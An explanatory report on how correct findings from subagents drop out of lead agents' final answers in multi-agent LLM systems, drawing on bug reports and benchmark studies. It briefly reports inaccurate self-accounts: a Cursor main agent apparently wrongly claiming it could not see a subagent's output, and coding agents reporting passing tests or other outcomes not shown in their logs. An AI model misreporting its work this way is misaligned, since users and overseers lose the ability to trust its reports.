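# How subagents' findings get lost when a lead agent writes the final answer

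## What happens between a subagent's report and the final answer?

Many AI research and coding systems use several instances of a language model on one task. One instance, the lead agent (also called the orchestrator or supervisor), divides the task, assigns the parts and writes the final answer for the user. Each of the others, called subagents, workers or executors, works on its own part and sends a written report to the lead agent. "Agent" has a narrow engineering meaning here. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, which describes a product that searches the web and writes cited reports, defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop, choosing each step based on the last result.

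Correct findings can go missing between the subagents' reports and the final answer. A subagent may find the one document that settles the question, yet the user never hears of it. A dropped finding is a correct, relevant result that some agent in the system obtained but that is missing from the final answer. Two kinds seem most likely to be dropped: lone findings, which only one subagent reported, and contrary findings, which conflict with the other reports or with what the lead agent already believes. Both risks follow from how designers split the work.

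### Why the work goes to separate agents

A language model answers from what it learned in training and from the text in its context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* compares to working memory. The window has to hold the instructions, the conversation, every web page that a search tool returns, the model's own reasoning and the answer it is writing. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. At that rate, the million-token windows of the company's newest models hold roughly 2,500 pages.

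With that much room, a single agent could often read everything itself. One argument against this is that models recall less accurately as the window fills, an effect engineers call context rot. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* traces it partly to the transformer, the architecture behind these models, in which every token can attend to every other. A text of n tokens has n² such pairs, so the model's attention is spread more thinly as n grows. The decline is gradual, but it persists in larger windows, and Anthropic still warns of it in the documentation for its million-token models.

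The other arguments for subagents are speed and cost. Subagents can work at the same time, and each has only its own material in context. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who wants the release years of five books. A single agent still has the web pages about the first book in its context when it reaches the fifth. With five subagents, each has only the pages about its own book.

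In the experiments that Stojanovska and colleagues ran, the lead agent received only each subagent's final answer. It saw none of the searches or pages behind it, and the subagents did not see one another's work. Anthropic's current developer documentation describes a similar arrangement. A subagent normally starts with a fresh context, and the lead agent passes it only a written prompt. (The exception is a "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of the lead agent's conversation.) The lead agent gets back only the subagent's last message.

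According to Anthropic, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and often returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. At 400 tokens per page, a subagent that used 40,000 tokens would be condensing 100 pages into between two and a half and five.

### One run of Anthropic's Research system

Anthropic described its Research feature in a June 2025 post. Willison (2025), a blogger previously sceptical of multi-agent designs, wrote after reading it that he was now "sold" on them. Anthropic also published example prompts for the system, which Chiao reprints in English beneath a Chinese translation of the post. The post and prompts together allow a fairly close reconstruction of one run.

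The lead agent first thinks through the user's question and writes a plan. It saves the plan to a memory outside its context, because the 2025 system cut off any context that grew past 200,000 tokens and the plan could have been lost. Then it creates subagents, three for most questions and ten or more for very broad ones. It gives each an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and limits on the task.

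Those limits came from experience. When early versions gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The published prompt therefore includes an instruction for the lead agent to avoid overlap. If no two subagents look in the same place, most findings will come from only one of them, so a finding reported by a single subagent is normal when the work is divided well.

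Each subagent then searches, evaluates the results and refines its next query. Under its prompt, it should follow a detailed process but write a concise report. When sources conflict, it should judge them by recency, quality and consistency with other facts, and report any conflict it cannot resolve. In the 2025 version, the lead agent waited for the whole batch of subagents to finish and could not redirect one mid-search. The subagents could not coordinate either, so one could not ask another to check a surprising finding. In Anthropic's current developer tools, subagents run in the background by default, and their reports arrive as they finish.

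After receiving the subagents' findings, the lead agent decides whether it needs more. If so, it creates more subagents or changes its strategy. Its instructions are to stop when further research brings diminishing returns, and to write the report itself rather than delegate it to a subagent. Combining the subagents' reports into one answer is the synthesis. When findings conflict, the lead agent follows nearly the same rule as the subagents, which is to consider recency and consistency with other facts and use its best judgement. The consistency test puts a contrary finding at a disadvantage because it disagrees with the other facts. However, the lead agent's prompt also includes an instruction to note discrepancies.

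A citation agent runs last. It receives the finished text and the source documents, and marks which source supports which claim. It may not change the wording, and according to its prompt, the system will reject its output if the text differs from the original. So the citation agent cannot restore the finding, even if the missing document is among its sources.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that this design, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 instances as subagents, beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test. It used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. These figures are dated, since the models are now several generations old. The 90.2% figure also measures the quality of final answers, which can improve greatly even if the system loses much of what its subagents found.

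Later systems follow the same general pattern. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) describes a framework that breaks a task into a tree of subtasks. Each subtask has a lead agent that sends out workers, waits for reports or finishes, and then condenses the reports into one result. Subtasks that depend on earlier results receive summaries of them. A finding may therefore pass from one agent's context to another's several times, and it can be lost at any of these handoffs.

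### Five points at which a finding can drop out

In an invented example, a user asks whether the maker of a certain pressure cooker ever recalled it. The lead agent sends one subagent to the manufacturer's website, one to news archives, one to shops and owners' forums, and one to the safety regulator. The first three find nothing. The one sent to the regulator finds a notice that the maker recalled units from March and April 2024 because the lid can open under pressure. The final answer should include the recall, the dates and the fault, but it can fail to do so in five ways.

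The subagent may leave the finding out of its report. Suppose the notice gives the model number with an extra letter at the end. The subagent assumes this is a different product and reports that the regulator lists no recall. The lead agent now has four reports that agree, and it can't recover the notice by reading them more carefully. Stojanovska and colleagues recorded a similar case. Their lead agent wanted the release year of *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel, but described it to the subagent as a film. Evidence of the book appeared three times in the subagent's search results, but the subagent guessed 1913, and the lead agent adopted the guess.

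The software may also fail to deliver the report. The fourth subagent might open the notice on its last permitted step, so that the run ends before it can write anything. One of the prompts in *AOrchestra* (2026), a system that creates subagents as a task requires them, includes a warning that the subagent's work "is lost" if it runs out of steps before it calls the finish command. In *HTN-Orchestrate*, the lead agent stops any work it no longer needs once it decides to finish. After three quick reports of "nothing found", it could easily judge a slow fourth subagent unnecessary. Anthropic's developer tools label output from a subagent that hit its turn limit as partial, and a lead agent that sees the label can resume the search or warn the user. If nothing tells the lead agent that a report is missing or incomplete, it could mistake three empty reports for a complete search.

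The report may also arrive intact and go unused. The notice sits in the fourth report between a list of prices and a remark on warranty terms. The lead agent drafts its answer from what the reports have in common and never mentions the notice in its reasoning. Anthropic warns developers that the lead agent may summarise a subagent's report, and tells them to add an explicit instruction if they want the user to see it word for word. *Insights Generator* (2026), a system that looks for patterns in the records of other agents' runs, uses a prompt to instruct its lead agent not to drop a hypothesis merely because few cases support it. Its subagents also write their full evidence to a file, but this helps only if the lead agent finds a summary too thin and decides to open the file.

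Fourth, the lead agent may consider the finding and reject it. It might reason that three subagents found nothing, that the maker would surely have posted a recall on its own site, and that the notice must concern another model. Stojanovska and colleagues quote an example in which a subagent correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The lead agent thought the year was 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." Rejection can be right, because subagents do misread notices and confuse products, but three reports against one may be weaker evidence than they seem. In another recorded run, a subagent could not open a page on the World Bank's site and did not mention this in its answer, so the lead agent kept sending requests that hit the same obstacle. If the recall page on the manufacturer's site had also failed to load, one of the three reports of "nothing found"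 would be no evidence that the product had not been recalled.

Finally, the finding may survive in a weakened form. The answer might read, "Some sources mention possible safety concerns with certain units; owners may wish to contact the manufacturer." This omits the recall, the dates and the fault, so an owner whose cooker dates from April 2024 has no clear reason to stop using it. Weakened findings also make it harder to measure a system's retention, the share of obtained findings still present in the final answer, because researchers must decide whether a sentence like this one counts.

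The remedy depends on where the finding was lost. If a subagent left a recall notice out of its report, better instructions to the lead agent about how to weigh reports will not recover it. A longer report might only make the notice harder to find if the lead agent received it but left it out of the answer. To avoid a "game of telephone", Anthropic suggests that subagents save some kinds of output to files and send the lead agent a short reference. It recommends this especially for structured output such as code and data visualisations. The method is harder to apply to a single sentence about a recall, because someone first has to recognise that the sentence is worth saving.

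### Why the reader cannot see the loss

In four of the five versions, the user could read "I found no recall of this model", which is also what they would read if no recall existed. Citations don't help the user tell the difference, because they attach only to claims in the text. The answer might even link to the manufacturer's page, which does not mention a recall.

To detect the loss, someone has to compare the final answer with the trajectories, the full records of what each agent searched, read and reasoned. Anthropic's tools store subagents' transcripts in separate files that developers can access, but a person who has only the answer can't make the comparison. When users complained that the Research system's agents were "not finding obvious information", its engineers could not tell whether bad queries, poor sources or broken tools were to blame until they added full tracing. Even a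 trajectory leaves some doubt. If the lead agent's written reasoning never mentions the notice, the agent probably overlooked it, but it may have weighed the notice without writing anything down.

Some omissions are harmless. Subagents are meant to condense what they find so that the lead agent's context stays short, and Stojanovska and colleagues point out that a lead agent that received every trajectory in full would lose that benefit. In the recall case, the fourth subagent also read the regulator's telephone number, the notice's reference code and several notices about other kitchen appliances. A user asking about this cooker doesn't need the notices about other appliances. The recall counts as a dropped finding because omitting it changes the answer to the user's question.

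It is harder to judge which details matter while the work is still going on. Anthropic warns that when agents summarise their own earlier work, heavy compression can remove details whose importance becomes clear only later. A subagent is even less able to judge, because it usually knows little beyond the prompt it received. Suppose the fourth subagent reports the recall but leaves out the months of manufacture because it considers them a minor detail. The subagent that read the owners' forums reports that the serial number shows when a cooker was made. With both facts, the lead agent could tell users how to check their own cooker, but it has received only the one about serial numbers.

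## What losses have been seen in deployed systems?

Few users or builders have published first-hand accounts of results going missing between agents. Seven accounts from 2026 are detailed enough to show roughly where the failure happened. Four come from the support forum for Cursor, an AI code editor, and only one involves web research. In six, the software delivered the wrong text or none. In the seventh, the lead agent had the report but did not use it. No account identifies a specific correct fact that the user never received, so the accounts are better evidence of failed handoffs than of dropped findings.

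### Reports that never arrived

Cursor's lead agent, which the company calls the main agent, can pass parts of a programming job to subagents. In the forum thread *Reports Not Reaching the Main Agent*, a user running a version from mid-July 2026 complained that subagents' reports kept failing to arrive. Cursor's staff replied that they had reproduced the problem. A subagent writes its detailed findings and then a short closing message, and sometimes the main agent receives only the closing message. The main agent then runs the subagent again to get the detail.

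The user can still open the full report from a card in the conversation. Staff suggested telling the main agent to read it there. The user can instead start the subagent with a slash command, which runs it in the main conversation, or configure it to put its complete findings in its last message.

This is a failure of delivery, the second of the five points, though the subagent's separate sign-off contributes to it. The repeated run is wasteful, but it shows that the lead agent noticed something was missing, which might not always happen. In the pressure-cooker example, a closing line such as "details above" would prompt a lead agent to request the details. But it could mistake a line such as "the regulator lists several notices for this maker" for the whole report, and the recall would be lost.

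Other builders, including Anthropic, deliberately pass on only the subagent's last message. According to *Preventing sub agents structured output post processing in a deep agent*, a thread on the forum of the software company LangChain, the lead agent in the company's Deep Agents toolkit receives a pre-built subagent's final message, not its full internal state. Even a data object that the subagent produced in a strictly checked format is not passed on automatically, so anything the developer wants the lead agent to know has to be in that message.

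A second Cursor thread, *Subagent (Bugbot) completes but result returns "connection was interrupted"*, concerns Bugbot, the product's built-in code reviewer. When the user asked for a review of a small change, Bugbot finished in seconds and saved a complete transcript, including its answer, to the user's disk. The main agent received only an error message about an interrupted connection, with advice to start a new review. This happened every time, whether or not Bugbot ran in the background.

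Staff called the user's diagnosis "basically correct" and placed the fault in the channel that returns the result. The fault also affected the subagent that reviews code for security problems. Restarting led to the same failure, and staff had no solid workaround. In a later reply, they still could not give a date for a fix, but they said recent releases had changed how the software handled connections and asked whether the problem persisted.

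In a third fault, the main agent never registered that its subagents had finished. In *I think Cursor is having issues seeing results from Subagent reviews*, the user tee-em described asking Anthropic's model Fable 5 for help with a refactor, during which it sent two subagents to review code in the background. Cursor notified tee-em that both had finished, but the main agent kept waiting, so tee-em opened each report and pasted it into the conversation by hand. Cursor staff knew of "some specific issues involving Fable and subagents" and asked whether other models had the same trouble.

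The account closest to deep research comes from DeerFlow, an open-source agent system published by ByteDance. deer-flow's *Release-blocking issues found in Ultra/user workflow testing* (2026) describes a tester's May 2026 trial of a release candidate on long web-research tasks in "Ultra" mode, which uses subagents. The subagents did their research, and the system's log recorded them as completed. The step that then added up how many tokens each had used crashed, and the error message replaced the subagent's result.

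The lead agent therefore received a technical error and the instruction to "continue with available context, or choose an alternative tool", and it repeated the research itself. The records showed zero tokens for subagents, so anyone checking the costs would have concluded that no subagent had done any work. In one run the interface also kept showing a finished subagent as busy, because it recognised only three fixed phrases as the end of a task and this error matched none of them.

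A separate tracker entry, deer-flow's *Subagent task completes internally but parent task result fails* (2026), states that a failure to report usage should not turn a successful result into a failed one. The entry is marked closed. Since the tester found the fault in a release candidate, it may never have affected ordinary users.

In all these cases, the main agent either got an obvious error or did not receive something it was waiting for. A bug report on the feedback site of Alma, another product in which agents delegate tasks, describes a failure that is easier to miss. According to *Crew Task sometimes returns previous tool result as completed output*, a task could be marked "completed" but return raw output from an earlier tool call instead of the subagent's summary. On 18 May 2026, one developer agent marked "completed" returned a message that it had been interrupted midway, with a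 list of the remaining work. The reporter warned that a lead agent might trust the status and miss that the work was incomplete.

Like Anthropic, Kindo labels incomplete text. According to *Child Agent Output Size Limits*, part of the documentation for Kindo's agent-building product, the software cuts off long subagent output and adds a marker to the text and a separate data field that the lead agent can check. Kindo also advises developers to have the subagent finish with a short, structured conclusion. This is similar to Cursor's third workaround, except that Cursor recommends putting the complete findings at the end rather than a compact version.

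### A synthesis that never reached the user

CAIPE is an open-source multi-agent system for people who run software platforms. Its lead agent, the supervisor, sends parts of a question to specialised subagents. In *Multi-Agent Synthesis Fix* (January 2026), Aradhyula, an engineer at Cisco, described a fault that appeared whenever a question needed several subagents. In one example, a user asks for a list of applications, a search of the documentation and information about a code repository. Three subagents answer, but the final answer includes only one of their responses.

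The cause was a single yes-or-no variable named `sub_agent_complete`. The software sends text to the user in small pieces as the agents produce it. When the first subagent finished, the software set the variable to "yes". It checked the variable before passing on each later piece and, because the value was "yes", discarded the piece. This removed the output of the second and third subagents and the supervisor's synthesis. When another function assembled the final answer, only the first subagent's text was left.

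This check probably did no harm while each question went to one subagent, since anything sent after a complete result would have been a repeat. With three subagents, it discarded the results of those that finished after the first. Aradhyula's account is not quite consistent about which result survived. In the summary it is the last subagent's, but in the explanation of the cause it is the first's, which fits the quoted code. Aradhyula also writes that users saw all the subagents' results as they streamed in, which is hard to reconcile with a check that discarded the later ones.

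Aradhyula lists the fix as in use. The test was to rerun the three-part question, and the expected result was a summary that drew on all three subagents.

This case is closest to the second point, failed delivery, but none of the five fully covers it because the missing text was the lead agent's own. Even if the lead agent had weighed all three reports perfectly, the user would still have received only one of them. Someone who saw only the final answer would naturally blame the lead agent's judgement, but rewriting its instructions would not have helped.

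### A report the lead agent had but did not use

In the remaining Cursor case, the subagent's report seems to have arrived. *Agent offers to run sub-agent but cant see results in 'user-visible summary'* describes a subagent that the user litecode had built to check whether forms comply with a set of rules. The main agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, offered to use it, and litecode agreed. When the subagent finished, the main agent wrote that the checklist had gone out "via the user-visible summary which I can't see directly". It proposed to audit the files itself, adding, "I know the conventions well." The user stopped it to avoid paying for the same work twice.

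A Cursor staff member replied that the main agent should be able to read both the summary and the subagent's response, so this looked like a hallucination, not a real limitation. They suspected the cause was a line in the main agent's instructions. After explaining that the user can already see the beginning of the result, the line reads "DO NOT regurgitate or reiterate its result unless asked." Opus 4.7, which the staff member called "famously quite literal", may have read a rule against repeating the result to the user as a rule against using it. They suggested telling the agent explicitly that it could read both texts.

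The staff member said this explanation was a guess, and nobody in the thread tested it. If it is right, an instruction meant to spare the user repetition led the main agent to set aside a whole report. This is the third of the five points, a report that arrives intact and goes unused. It came to light only because the main agent announced what it was doing. If it had audited the files without comment, litecode would have received a normal-looking compliance audit that left out any problem only the subagent had caught.

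### Why the cases give no rate

None of the seven cases describes a research system whose lead agent read a correct finding from a single subagent and then left it out of the answer. People post on a support forum when they can see that something is wrong, and in most of these cases they saw an error message, a main agent that kept waiting, or a bill for doing the work twice. A lead agent that reads four reports and leaves one sentence out produces none of these signs. The public accounts therefore over-represent failed delivery, and losses at the other points may not be rare even though few accounts describe them.

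The accounts also can't show how common these losses are, because they don't include the total number of runs. Cursor's staff wrote that the main agent "sometimes" gets only the closing message, without saying in how many runs. The Bugbot failure happened every time for one user, who may have had an unusual set-up. DeerFlow's tester saw the crash "across multiple Ultra runs" of one pre-release version. The four threads about Cursor may reflect the size of its forum more than its reliability. Builders also change this software constantly, so even an accurate count from July could be wrong by December.

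As far as the accounts show, the losses were mostly time and tokens. In Cursor's closing-message case and in DeerFlow, the work was done twice, and tee-em recovered the reports by hand. Repeating the work does not always recover the same findings, though, because a lead agent that searches again with different queries could miss the one page that a subagent had already read.

### How builders try to limit the loss

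Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) describes the problem in more general terms. It reports that teams set up separate agents for planning, execution, review and iteration, then found that they "suffered from lost context at each handoff". Anthropic blames the way these teams divided the work. For example, an agent that writes tests for another agent's code does not have the other agent's reasons for its choices. Anthropic advises keeping tasks together when they need the same context, so that the agent that builds a feature also tests it.

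By that standard, research is a good candidate for splitting. In Anthropic's example, one subagent researches market trends in Asia and another researches trends in Europe, and neither needs anything from the other while it works. But the advice only reduces the number of handoffs, and each subagent still has to condense what it found.

In another of Anthropic's examples, a customer reports that an order isn't working, and a subagent looks up the order history. The history is more than 2,000 tokens long, but the agent handling the complaint receives only 50 to 100 tokens, which in the sample code contain the order's status and purchase date. That is probably enough for most complaints. But if the history also showed that the customer had bought an incompatible part the week before, the agent diagnosing the fault would not see it.

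Anthropic suggests saving outputs to files, which lets some results bypass the lead agent and uses fewer tokens than copying them through several conversations. But the Cursor cases show that the main agent still has to find and open the saved findings. Bugbot's complete answer was on the user's disk the whole time, and the full reports in the closing-message case were one click away.

In a more recent Anthropic experiment, agents communicated mainly through shared storage. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how one lead agent and 999 helpers were set to write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents used a common database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work, and submitted their proofs to a common code repository. In an earlier project on the same theorem, the first attempts failed because agents lost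 track of the project's state. The project recovered after it moved to a platform that recorded how the statements depended on each other and which ones still needed a proof.

With this arrangement, any other agent can use a helper's result directly, so the result doesn't depend on the lead agent including it in a summary. A computer can also check a proof, so a correct proof found by one helper out of 999 is as good as one found by all of them. A recall notice found by one subagent can't be checked this way, so someone still has to decide whether to believe it.

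*Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, describes two communication failures that occur when one agent manages others. Agents assume that they share information with their subagents when they do not, and subagents do not by default send their manager messages meant for the rest of the team. Yan attributes this to models not having been trained in settings that required it. Cognition has worked on both problems and is still improving on them. Yan lists as one open question how a subagent can raise a discovery that should change what the others are doing.

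Cognition also deliberately has one agent reject some of another's findings, which is the fourth point, considered rejection. A separate reviewer examines the code that Devin writes and finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. Devin then filters these bugs based on what the user asked for. Without the filter, the two agents could get stuck in a loop or start on work that nobody wanted. Yan thinks today's models make reasonable filtering decisions if developers write dedicated prompts, but gives no figure for how often Devin discards a real bug.

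### What coding agents leave out of their own reports

There is a large body of indirect evidence for the first point, where a subagent leaves something out of its report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared what coding agents did with what they said they had done. The agents were working for real developers, and most of the sessions came from Anthropic's Claude Code. They reported to a developer rather than a lead agent, but the developer was in a similar position, with a final message to read and no direct memory of the work behind it.

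For each session, the researchers took the agent's last message, used a language model to split it into claims, and matched the claims to the log of the agent's actions, such as reading a file or running a command. Across 5,115 sessions, the last messages mentioned an average of 9.4% of the actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median last message contained four claims.

Most of that omission follows from the counting method, which ties each claim to at most one action. A report with four claims can therefore cover at most four of 59 actions, or just under 7%. A sentence such as "I updated all ten files" counts as one claim. The researchers also compared only the last message with the log of the whole session, so an edit that the agent described only in an earlier message counts as omitted. Few developers want to hear about every file that an agent opened, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich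 point out that a report mentioning every action would be as long as the log. The 9.4% is a share of actions, many of them routine, rather than the share of findings that survive.

Other results from the study matter more for the first handoff. Reports from sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's lines left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions than reports from other sessions. A lead agent therefore could not identify the subagent whose work needs checking by looking for the least detailed report.

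Agents also rarely mentioned what they had not done, though a statement like "I could not open the manufacturer's recall page" may be the most useful sentence in a report to a lead agent. Such statements made up 5.3% of the claims, compared with 62.7% about actions and 32% about outcomes. The study's data don't show how many more there should have been.

Some of the reported outcomes had no visible basis in the log. One agent reported that all tests passed, but the log showed only text searches through the test files. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36. They drew that sample from claims that simple text matching could not settle, so the supported share of all claims is probably higher. The language model that did the matching accepted about two-thirds of the same sample, so the researchers draw no conclusions from its overall count of unsupported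 claims.

The reports also reflected the agents' plans. When an agent followed its stated plan, its report tended to match the log. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead. The measure is coarse because it compares only the order of broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. It also does not show that the reports stated false results. Still, subagents usually make their discoveries after a search takes an unexpected turn. If their reports show the same tendency, a subagent that finds a recall notice while looking up prices may write about prices and leave out the notice.

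## How much of what research agents find is missing from their reports?

In the most direct measurement so far, research agents left out or only partly reported 47% of the listed facts in the material they had retrieved. How bad that is depends on what the researchers counted as a fact and which facts the agents left out.

To measure retention, researchers list the facts that a good answer could contain, check which of them appear in the retrieved material, and calculate what share of those also appear in the final report. Suppose the list for the pressure-cooker question has eight facts, and the web pages that the agents opened contain five: the maker recalled some units, it made them in March and April 2024, the lid can open under pressure, the serial number shows when a cooker was made, and owners can get a free replacement lid. The report includes the recall, the fault and the meaning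 of the serial number, but it dates the affected units only to "2024" and omits the replacement lid. Three of the five facts appear in full, so retention is 60%. With half credit for the vague date, it would be 70%.

The three facts that the agents never found lower coverage but do not affect retention. Coverage is the share of the whole list that the report contains, which is 3/8 here. If the model adds a listed fact that came from its training and not from retrieval, coverage rises but retention stays the same.

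### The DRBench Pro test

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built the lists for *DRBench Pro* from Wikipedia. They started from the article on a topic and had a language model choose links to related articles, up to three links away. Each link became a fact to check. In the case about roguelikes, a genre of video game, one chain leads from the genre to the 1980 game *Rogue*, then to permadeath (a character who dies stays dead), then to "save scumming" (restoring a copied save file to undo a death). Each case has about 306 such facts. The agents see only a broad question about the topic. The model wrote this question with instructions not to name the linked articles.

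Huang and colleagues ran the retention test on 24 cases with seven models, all in the same multi-agent framework. Each model divides the question into three parts, and three research units work on them in parallel, searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Each unit returns short notes. The model can start one more unit if it finds a gap, and then writes the report from the question and the notes. This is close to the lead-agent design, with the same model in every role.

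A judge model marked each fact as fully covered, partly covered or absent, and only full coverage counted. The reports did not fully cover 47.0% of the facts that the retrieved material fully covered. The table gives the percentage of these facts each model kept. The report lengths are averages over all 144 benchmark cases.

| Model | All facts | One link away | Two links away | Three links away | Words per report |
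|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 65.6 | 88.1 | 63.0 | 45.8 | 2,302 |
| MiniMax M3 | 56.7 | 79.0 | 55.2 | 35.4 | 1,995 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.5 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 32.8 | 1,477 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.7 | 74.7 | 52.0 | 34.0 | 1,380 |
| GLM 5.2 | 52.0 | 84.1 | 49.6 | 30.1 | 1,599 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.7 | 66.5 | 48.4 | 22.9 | 630 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 36.4 | 66.3 | 28.8 | 16.0 | 859 |

The further facts were from the main topic, the smaller the share of them each model kept. The model with the longest reports kept the most, but length does not fully explain the ranking. Gemma 4 31B wrote the shortest reports and still kept a larger share than Qwen3.7 Plus. Gemma also had less to condense, since it opened about nine passages per case in the full benchmark, compared with Qwen's 24.

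Summary scores make the loss look much smaller. Huang and colleagues also scored the retrieved material and the reports for breadth, a weighted average of how well they cover the main directions of a topic. DeepSeek V4 Flash's reports had 89.9% of the breadth score of its retrieved material but kept only 56.5% of the facts. This is partly because breadth gives the most weight to facts one link away, which the reports kept most often. But the reports kept only 89.8% of even those facts, so they had probably also gained facts that the judge did not find in the retrieved material, which would offset some of the missing ones in the breadth score.

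### Where the facts went, and whether they mattered

The test compares the retrieved material with the report but doesn't check the notes in between, so it can't distinguish facts that a research unit left out of its notes from facts that the model ignored when it wrote the report. Huang and colleagues discuss the losses as a matter of writing and synthesis, but they did not score the notes separately. Much of the loss could have happened in the notes, because a unit had to condense up to twelve passages of up to 6,000 characters each, or roughly 12,000 words in total. To separate the two steps, researchers would have to score the notes as well, or plant a recognisable fact in one unit's notes and check whether it appears in the report.

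Many of the missing facts may also have been reasonable to leave out. One fact in the roguelike case is that some programs use preset "seed" numbers to generate very large game worlds. Huang and colleagues call it "an optional technical extension", and a user who asked about the history of the genre would lose little without it. A sensible editor would also cut more of the facts three links away than closer ones, so the decline with distance does not by itself show carelessness.

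The losses one link away, which ranged from about a tenth of the facts to a third, are more worrying. One such fact in the roguelike case is that *Beneath Apple Manor*, a 1978 game, came before *Rogue*. The user had asked how the genre began, so an answer without that fact would have a real gap. But nobody has sorted the missing facts by whether users needed them, so even the figures for one link are not an error rate.

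### Longer reports and more layers

Longer reports did not reliably cover more, so lack of space may not explain why agents leave facts out. Huang and colleagues reran the seven models on 24 cases with a target of 1,200 words. Qwen3.8 Max's reports shrank by 47%, from 2,252 words to 1,198, but their overall coverage score fell by only 12%, from 49.11 to 43.31. Two models wrote more with the target. Gemma 4 31B went from 643 words to 1,035 and gained about two points, while Qwen3.7 Plus went from 878 to 1,163 and lost more than two. The agents also repeated their research, so some of these changes may come from differences in what they found.

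A system with more layers of summarising can still cover more than a simpler one. LangChain Open Deep Research, an open-source system that uses most of its model calls to summarise web pages, scored 57.11 for coverage, against 45.43 for the simpler framework. Both systems used DeepSeek V4 Flash on the same 24 cases.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of summarising. LangChain's system made about 134 successful searches per case, against ten for the simpler framework, and it searched the web instead of a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Its reports were also about five times as long, at 7,130 words. The scores measure coverage, so LangChain's system could have kept a smaller share of what it found than the simpler framework did. A system that finds 200 facts and keeps half of them reports 100, while one that finds 80 and keeps three-quarters reports 60. The first is better for the user, even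 though it drops more facts.

### Evidence obtained but not cited

*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates failures to find evidence from failures to report it. In its main experiments, eleven models investigated reconstructed cyberattacks. Each worked as a single agent, searching logs and writing a report that had to cite individual log records for every step of the attack. The researchers had worked out which combinations of records would prove each step, so they could check whether the agent's searches had returned such a combination and whether the report cited one.

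On average, the searches returned sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the steps that the logs could prove, but the reports cited sufficient evidence for only 25.0%. The agents therefore failed to cite sufficient evidence for about 44% of the steps they could have proved from their search results. This is close to the 47% in Huang and colleagues' test, but the two studies measure such different things that the match is probably a coincidence.

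Wang and colleagues also compared investigations of the same attack with full and reduced logs. They looked for attack steps that the report from the full logs proved and the report from the reduced logs did not, even though the reduced logs still contained enough evidence. When the reduced logs came only from individual computers and not from the network, the eleven models missed 44 such steps in total. For 12 of them (27.3%), the second investigation had obtained the evidence but not cited it. For the other 32, it had never obtained the evidence.

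The proportions changed when the logs went back only a limited time, with a different limit for each type of log, a setting Wang and colleagues call "tiered retention". Here, the agents had obtained the evidence in 15 of 27 losses (55.6%). Across all six kinds of reduced logs, the agents had the evidence in 67 of 134 losses, so better searching would address only about half of them. The percentages apply only to steps that the first report had proved, so they are not the share of all obtained evidence that agents fail to cite.

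Findings that depended on several records were the least likely to be adequately cited. Of the steps for which agents had obtained the evidence, they adequately cited about 71% when one record was enough to prove the step and about 41% when the proof needed a fixed pair of records. If subagents had done the searching, the two records could have ended up in different subagents' reports, like the serial numbers and the months of manufacture in the pressure-cooker example.

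In one investigation, an agent searched for a suspicious web domain and found 22 records. They contained full proof of five steps of the attack, including the delivery of the first malicious file. The report did not adequately cite any of the five, but it presented an unrelated command on a local computer as part of an attack. Since the task was to reconstruct the attack, it is hard to see these omissions as sensible editing.

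But a report can include a finding without citing all the evidence for it. In another investigation, the report described a program's activity and cited the records of it starting and loading a file, but not the record of it stopping. The scoring rule required all three, so the step counted as unproved. How often this happens varies by model. GPT-6 Astra's reports cited none of the relevant records for 80.3% of the steps it had evidence for but did not adequately cite. For GPT-5.5, the figure was 43.5%, so more than half of its gaps were incomplete citations.

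### Findings that disappear in revision

A finding that reaches a draft can still be lost before the final version. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had five deep-research systems write reports and then revise them after simulated user feedback. The feedback asked for missing content, asked for a different format, or only told the system to reflect on its report and revise it.

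The researchers graded each draft against a list of points that experts thought a good report should contain. They calculated the break rate, which is the share of points at least partly covered in the first draft that scored lower in the second. Averaged over the three kinds of feedback, it ranged from 16% to 28% across the five systems. Break rates were highest, from 23.5% to 38.6%, when the feedback asked for missing content. The systems usually added what the user had asked for but made something else in the report worse.

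Format requests also broke 14.0% to 27.8% of the points. This is stronger evidence of error than the retention figures, because a user who asks for bullet points hasn't given the system a reason to remove content. Poor searching can't explain the loss, since the points were already in the draft. Chen and colleagues tried more detailed prompts and a separate subagent for revision, but neither solved the problem.

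The break rate probably overstates the damage somewhat. It includes points that went from fully to partly covered, and it counts only falls in score, so any inconsistency in the grading pushes it up. The systems are also old (the OpenAI one, for example, ran on o4-mini). If current lead agents have the same weakness, a lead agent that updates its draft whenever a new subagent report arrives could drop or weaken earlier findings with each update.

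### Combining the work of several subagents

None of these measurements compares subagents' reports with the final answer. Two other studies examine lead agents with subagents more directly, but neither measures how much of the subagents' findings the final answer keeps.

Gottesman, Yona and colleagues (2026), in *MULTILOOP*, used a coding agent to improve a multi-agent search system by repeatedly rewriting its prompts, tools and code. To see what went wrong before and after, they read 11 trajectories in which the rewriting had turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. They sorted the failures into seven categories:

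- poor decisions about when and how to use subagents
- misuse of tools
- losing track of the task's constraints
- applying the wrong criterion to a relevant source
- misreading a source
- failing to connect correct results from different sources or subagents
- wordy final answers

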